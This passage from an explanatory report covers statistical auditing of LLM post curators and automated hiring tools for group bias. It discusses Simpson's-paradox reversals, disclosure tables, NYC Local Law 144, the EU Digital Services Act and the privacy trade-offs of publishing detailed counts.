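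Downey estimates that if there were no real trends, three subgroups would all go against the overall trend one time in eight. That estimate is too high for most tables, because the overall trend comes from the same people as the subgroup trends and usually follows them. The estimate is a better guide to a ranking audit in which topic mix largely determines the pooled gap, so luck alone could produce the R and L reversal as often as one time in four.

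The same point applies when an auditor reads a probability that a reversal is real. Nehmiz describes a method that starts by treating all tables as equally likely and then updates on the observed counts. For R and L, it gives a probability of about 88%, if posts are independent. The starting probability of a reversal in that direction was only one in 120, but most of the increase comes from the lopsided topic mix, which nobody disputes. The 88% is much less impressive when compared with the one-in-four chance that luck would put L ahead in both topics.

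### Automated searches

Search programs can find far more reversals than a person could check. To look for them, Yang and colleagues compared two groups within subsets of large data sets, then split each subset by another variable. They found 3,880 reversals in a census file of 48,842 people and about 1.46 million in a health survey of 253,681. Their definition allows some ties, so not all of these are strict reversals.

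Yang and colleagues group reversals that are redundant because they are based on the same records. In each of their four real data sets, between 20.3% and 47.8% of the reversals shared a group with at least one other. They can also skip subsets with less than 0.1% of the records, which would be fewer than 49 people in the census file.

To check whether a reversal is robust, Yang and colleagues randomly change 5% of the outcomes, repeat this 10,000 times, and count how often the reversal survives. Reversals based on larger subsets survived more often. But this test does not measure sampling error. In the R and L example, L's lead in news would survive about 99% of the time and its lead in diaries only about 81%, because the random changes would swamp the 80 real diary picks. Judged by sampling error, however, the news lead is less certain than the diary lead.

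Teng and Lin's De-paradox Tree first splits the data into subsets in which the two groups being compared are as similar as possible on their other characteristics. It then searches within those subsets for smaller groups with opposite effects. In a ranking audit, the first step could reveal that the two groups have different mixes of topics, and the second could reveal opposite effects that cancel out when combined. When Teng and Lin planted two unusual subgroups in a data set, the tree found both, while a competing method found neither. Any subgroup the tree finds in an audit would still need testing on posts that the search had not used.

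### Settling a disputed case

An auditor can test a suspected reversal by fixing the groups and topics before collecting new lists from new authors. Without new data, the auditor can search for reversals among half the authors and test them on the other half. L's lead should hold in each topic when the auditor resamples by author and by list. If the groups come from inferred labels, the lead should also hold under plausible assumptions about wrong or unknown labels.

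More posts would help, but doubling the number in the R and L example, with the same true rates, would give the news gap only about an even chance of reaching significance.

Because the auditor controls the lists, a better design would give each list 25 posts from each group on each topic. Both groups would then have the same topic mix, so a reversal across topics would be impossible and the pooled gap would measure the average gap within topics. If the selection rates stayed the same, 10,000 posts arranged this way would put L's average lead at 2.4 standard errors instead of 1.9. The rates might change because the curator would be choosing from different lists, but the auditor would be measuring the disputed preference directly.

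## What an audit report should disclose

Auditors who disagree about which rate matters can still publish the same table of counts, provided the report explains how they produced it. Measuring total visibility requires the number of posts the curator picked from each group. Comparing groups within the same topic requires those counts by topic, and checking whether differences cancel out in the pooled data requires them by model and prompt as well.

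### The disclosure list

| What to disclose | Wrong conclusion it helps prevent |
|---|---|
| Posts shown and picked, by group, stratum, model and prompt | An average gap holds for every topic and every model |
| How the auditor built the pool and the lists | The curator changed, when only the posts did |
| The comparison set | One audit found more bias than another, when it only subtracted a different share |
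| Posts with unknown labels, shown and picked | A gap among labelled authors holds for all authors |
| Pooled and within-stratum rates, side by side | Equal treatment within topics means equal visibility, or unequal visibility means unequal treatment |
| The weights behind every average | The size of an adjusted gap is a fixed property of the curator |
| The gap split into a within-stratum part and a mix part | The whole gap has one source |
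| Intervals that allow for repeated authors and lists | A pattern would recur, when it depends on a few prolific authors |
| A test of whether gaps differ between strata | An average of zero means no effect anywhere |
| Strata fixed in advance, with a reason for each | A grouping found by trying many is strong evidence |
| The question behind each headline number | One number settles the whole dispute |

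The counts matter most, because readers can use them to calculate the rates, try other weights and split the gap themselves. In the November audit, every combination of settings used the same lists, so a full breakdown of its 44 demographic categories by 18 topics would need 792 counts of posts shown and 71,280 counts of posts picked, which would fit in an ordinary spreadsheet. Readers can't calculate intervals from the counts, though, because the counts don't show which posts share an author or a list. The auditor has to calculate the intervals or release anonymous identifiers.

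A report should also state the null hypothesis of any test of whether gaps differ, because such tests can be misdescribed. Morosini and colleagues, for example, described tests of whether all effects were zero as tests of whether the effects were equal.

An audit report should state what each headline number measures, as the April audit shows. Pagan and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict which posts a model would pick, then measured how much each feature contributed to the predictions. The polarisation score of a post had an importance between 0.108 and 0.125, depending on the model, while the author's gender, politics and minority status each had less than 0.03. The low score for politics does not show that politics hardly matters, because left-leaning authors still had a selection rate of about 15%, against 9% for right-leaning ones. The importance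 score measures how much the author's label adds to the prediction when the post's content is also included, whereas the selection rates measure which authors reached readers. Pagan and colleagues interpret the two together as indirect discrimination through content.

### A specimen report

The example below applies the list to R and L and adds some more invented details. Each group has 500 authors with ten posts each, and the outcomes of any two posts by the same author have a correlation of 0.1.

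| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Curator | One model (version and test date given), one prompt ("Rank these posts"), text only |
| Pool | 10,000 posts by 1,000 authors, in 100 random lists of 100, with ten picks per list |
| Comparison set | All posts shown. R wrote 50% of them and 73% of the picks, a representation gap of +23 points |
| Labels | Authors' own survey answers; no unknowns |
| Strata | Topic, fixed before the test because the groups write about different things and an operator can ask for a different mix |
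| Weights | One half for each topic, matching the pool |
| Do the gaps differ? | L's lead is 1.25 points larger in news than in diaries (p = 0.40; null hypothesis: equal gaps) |

| Topic | R: shown | R: picked | L: shown | L: picked | L's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 4,000 | 720 (18%) | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 2.0 (−1.0 to 5.0) |
| Diaries | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 4,000 | 70 (1.75%) | 0.75 (−0.1 to 1.6) |
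| Both topics | 5,000 | 730 (14.6%) | 5,000 | 270 (5.4%) | −9.2 (−10.7 to −7.7) |

| Headline number | Question |
|---|---|
| R leads by 9.2 points (7.7 to 10.7) | How much more often did the curator pick a post by R than a post by L? |
| L leads by 1.4 points (−0.3 to 3.1) | What would the gap be if both groups had the pool's topic mix and the rates within topics stayed the same? |
| Topic mix adds 10.6 points to R's lead (9.7 to 11.4) | How much of the pooled gap goes with the difference in topics? |

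These intervals allow for repeated authors only, and a real audit would have to allow for lists too.

The specimen supports two misleading summaries, one for each side. R's critics could write, "The curator favours R by nine points", which suggests that it prefers a post by R to a similar post by L. The curator's defenders could write, "After adjusting for topic, the curator favours L", which hides R's much greater visibility and presents a lead that could be due to chance as a fact. An accurate sentence is longer:

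> The curator picked R's posts 2.7 times as often as L's. The groups' different topics account for this gap, and the curator showed no clear preference between their posts on the same topic.

### New York City's rules for hiring tools

The closest legal model comes from hiring. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The city Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors of tools that select candidates to calculate each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The impact ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Employers must publish these figures with the number of applicants in each group.

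Publishing the counts lets readers catch errors, including one in the rule. The rule's example audit reports that a tool selected 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, or 50%, for an impact ratio of 0.97. But the same example lists 90 of 205 Hispanic men and 82 of 190 Hispanic women as selected, or 172 of 395 (43.5%) in total. The first count has 32 more selections but only 13 more applicants, which is impossible. The second set of figures also matches the example's totals for men and women, so the correct impact ratio is probably 0.84.

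The rule requires separate rates for combined categories of sex and race, such as Black women. Buyl and De Bie show why with an invented example in which men and women do equally well overall, as do lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people, but lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women do worse than darker-skinned men and lighter-skinned women. In the city's example, women's overall impact ratio of 0.979 hides opposite gaps within racial groups. Asian men are selected at a higher rate than Asian women (52.0% against 45.8%), while Black men are selected at a lower rate than Black women (42.0% against 45.7%).

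These are within-stratum rates, but the strata are only groups of people. The rule doesn't require separate rates by job or employer, the strata most likely to produce a reversal like Berkeley's. It even lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool.

Suppose Berkeley's six largest departments were six employers sharing one tool. The pooled table would give women an impact ratio below 0.7, and federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact under the four-fifths rule. If men and women had applied to the six employers in the same proportions, women would have the higher selection rate and men's ratio would be about 0.9. Readers could not discover this from the required table because it pools the employers. The 1978 federal guidelines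 on which the city based its calculation were stricter and called for employers to keep such records for each job.

Tools that score candidates raise a similar problem. For these tools, the rule compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. If applicants for one job tend to score higher than applicants for another, a group's rate depends partly on which jobs its members applied for.

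In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 audits under the law that they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They could not identify the job in 62% of the audits, and often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports on HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses. In some other audits, the reported selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number of applicants.

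### Bounds for unknown groups

Local Law 144 requires the number of people whose group is unknown, but not how many of them the tool selected. Gerchick and colleagues show what this leaves open. If a group has n known applicants and s selections, and x people are unknown, the group's true rate lies between

s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

The lowest and highest possible impact ratios for a group come from assuming that everyone whose group is unknown belongs to it, and that the tool rejected all of them or selected all of them. The city's specimen has 250 unknowns, so women's impact ratio of 0.979 could be anywhere from 0.81 to 1.17. Among the published audits that gave the number of unknowns, 70% of impact ratios had a lower bound under 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the unknowns are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the unknowns had the same mix of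 groups as everyone else, the figure was 28%.

Reporting how many unknowns the curator picked makes the bounds much narrower. In the April audit, left-leaning authors had about 269 picks out of 1,790 posts in an average condition, while authors of unknown leaning had about 316 out of 3,660. The formula above puts the left's true selection rate between 4.9% and 72%. The upper figure is impossible, because it would require almost 4,000 picks and the curator made only 1,000. Once an auditor uses the 316, the lowest possible rate comes from adding all the unknown authors' rejected posts to the left's total, and the highest comes from adding all their picked posts:

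269/(1,790 + 3,344) = 5.2% and (269 + 316)/(1,790 + 316) = 27.8%

The range is still wide, but it requires no assumption about the missing labels.

### Enforcement in 2026

Local Law 144 is in force but has had little effect. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that enforcement was "ineffective". *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the Comptroller also faulted the city's reviews of bias audits and that the city agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, conducts bias audits.

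In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026) still described significant gaps in enforcement. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how automated tools affect employees. Such a study could compare employers or jobs, but bias audits still don't have to make those comparisons.

### The Digital Services Act and voluntary guidance

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, covers content ranking directly but doesn't prescribe any selection rate. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X, must assess each year whether their systems create serious risks, such as discrimination. Article 37 makes them pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its legal duties and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The platform must publish the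 report but can remove confidential information. A platform could therefore receive a positive opinion even if the published report doesn't include how often its system showed posts by any group of authors.

The act's rules on data access may be more useful for a ranking audit. Under Article 40, approved researchers can request internal platform data to study these risks, and detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. A researcher could ask X how many posts on each topic its system considered and showed. Group labels would be harder to get, because platforms don't usually ask authors about their politics, and EU data-protection law specially protects information about political opinions. Researchers would probably need to survey consenting users, as the November audit did.

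Access to public data is a separate right under the same article. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers that access.

Voluntary guidance comes closer to the disclosure list. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), researchers at Google proposed a short document to accompany each model, with results broken down by relevant factors and combinations of them. The factors can include groups of people and conditions of use, and the document should include confidence intervals where possible. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, a 2021 paper by Solon Barocas and colleagues, argues that evaluators should document the choices behind such a breakdown because those choices can affect the conclusions. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that laws could require model cards, or similar documents about data sets, to explain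 how an auditor combined data.

An auditor could follow this guidance by choosing topic as a factor and reporting each group's selection rate within each topic, or by reporting rates for gender and age alone. Neither the guidance nor the two laws require selection rates within topics.

### What the LLM-curator audits released

| | April audit | November audit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Full text | Full text |
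| Code | GitHub | GitHub, with a permanent copy on Zenodo |
| Posts | From public data sets | Withheld; synthetic example supplied |
| Unknown labels | 13.6% for gender, 36.6% for leaning, 48.4% for minority status | None |
| Comparison set | Whole pool | Posts passed over |
| Picks by group within each topic | Not printed | Not printed |

Both audits disclose much more about their method than a typical hiring audit. The November paper comes with files of regression coefficients and a permanent code archive, whereas Gerchick and colleagues found that employers replaced old hiring audit reports with new ones at the same web address. Pagan and colleagues withheld the real posts because the survey's ethics approval bars sharing data that links posts to respondents. They released synthetic data instead, which lets others run the code but not check the findings. By comparison, the project page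 for the audit of X, *Using Agents to Automate Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, had no link to data or code as of May 2026.

The April paper describes the same Twitter/X pool twice, with different topic shares. News makes up 44.6% of the posts in one description and 41.2% in the other, and diaries and daily life make up 24.8% and 29.1%, respectively. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It could come from counting the 5,000 original posts in one place and the repeated draws in the other, or from treating posts without a clear topic differently, and a table of counts would settle the question.

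The published formulas also reveal a problem with comparing the two audits' effect sizes. Both papers use R², the share of the variation in selection that goes with a feature. For numerical features, they calculate it from d, the difference between the picked posts and the comparison posts in standard deviations:

April: R² = d²/(d² + 4)

November: R² = d²/(d² + 1/(p(1 − p)))

Here p is the fraction of posts picked. The April formula assumes the two sets of posts are the same size. If one post in ten is picked, the last term in the November formula is 11.1 instead of 4, so the same small difference gives an R² just over a third as large.

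This affects one of the April audit's main results. Pagan and colleagues report an average R² of 0.055 for polarisation and 0.023 for topic, and call polarisation the strongest bias. With the November formula, the figure for polarisation would be roughly 0.02, about the same as for topic, which needs no such correction because it isn't a numerical feature. The R² figures therefore don't establish that polarisation is the strongest bias, though it may be, since the random forest also ranked it first.

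### Objections to publishing more

Detailed tables can expose individuals. The November panel had 17 Asian authors and 12 authors without a high-school education, so a count for one of these groups within a rare topic might describe a single person. Anyone who recognised that person's posts could then learn one of their survey answers. Buyl and De Bie note that people from disadvantaged groups may have good reason not to disclose such information.

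Hiding small cells helps only if readers can't work them out from the totals. If a report left out R's ten diary picks but printed 730 picks overall and 720 in news, a reader could subtract to find the missing number. The auditor would also have to hide other cells, merge topics or round the counts. Any minimum cell size should be a number of authors, not posts, because 30 posts might come from three people. The auditor can still use the full data to calculate the standardised rates and the split of the gap.

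Local Law 144 is a poor model for protecting privacy. It lets auditors leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must still report the group's size and selection rate. In the city's second example, which has 168 applicants, some groups have only four people, or 2.4% of the total, so the auditor couldn't exclude them even from the ratios.

An auditor who has already recorded every pick and labelled every topic can produce the counts without running the model again. Reliable results for each stratum can be harder to get, because they often need many more posts and authors. They quickly become impossible if the auditor combines attributes. The nine attributes in the November audit have more than 500,000 possible combinations, but the audit had only 1,000 authors. A sensible report would give precise intervals for the few strata chosen in advance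 and make no claims about the rest. Publishing a data file saves work for others. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding hiring audits and extracting their results, many of them from tables that software couldn't easily read.

The most serious objection is that a report with more numbers gives people more to quote selectively. Auditors can also report selectively, by trying several data sets or models and publishing the most favourable result, which Gerchick and colleagues call "discrimination-hacking". Choosing the headline numbers in advance and printing the pooled and within-topic rates in the same table make selective reporting harder, but a company can still quote only one of the rates.

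But short reports don't prevent misleading claims either. One vendor in Gerchick and colleagues' study announced that an audit had ensured its screening was free of bias, although the public version apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another audit, based entirely on test data, had a dashboard that showed every result in green. If those reports had included full counts, the companies could still have made the same claims, but a journalist or a rejected applicant could have checked them.
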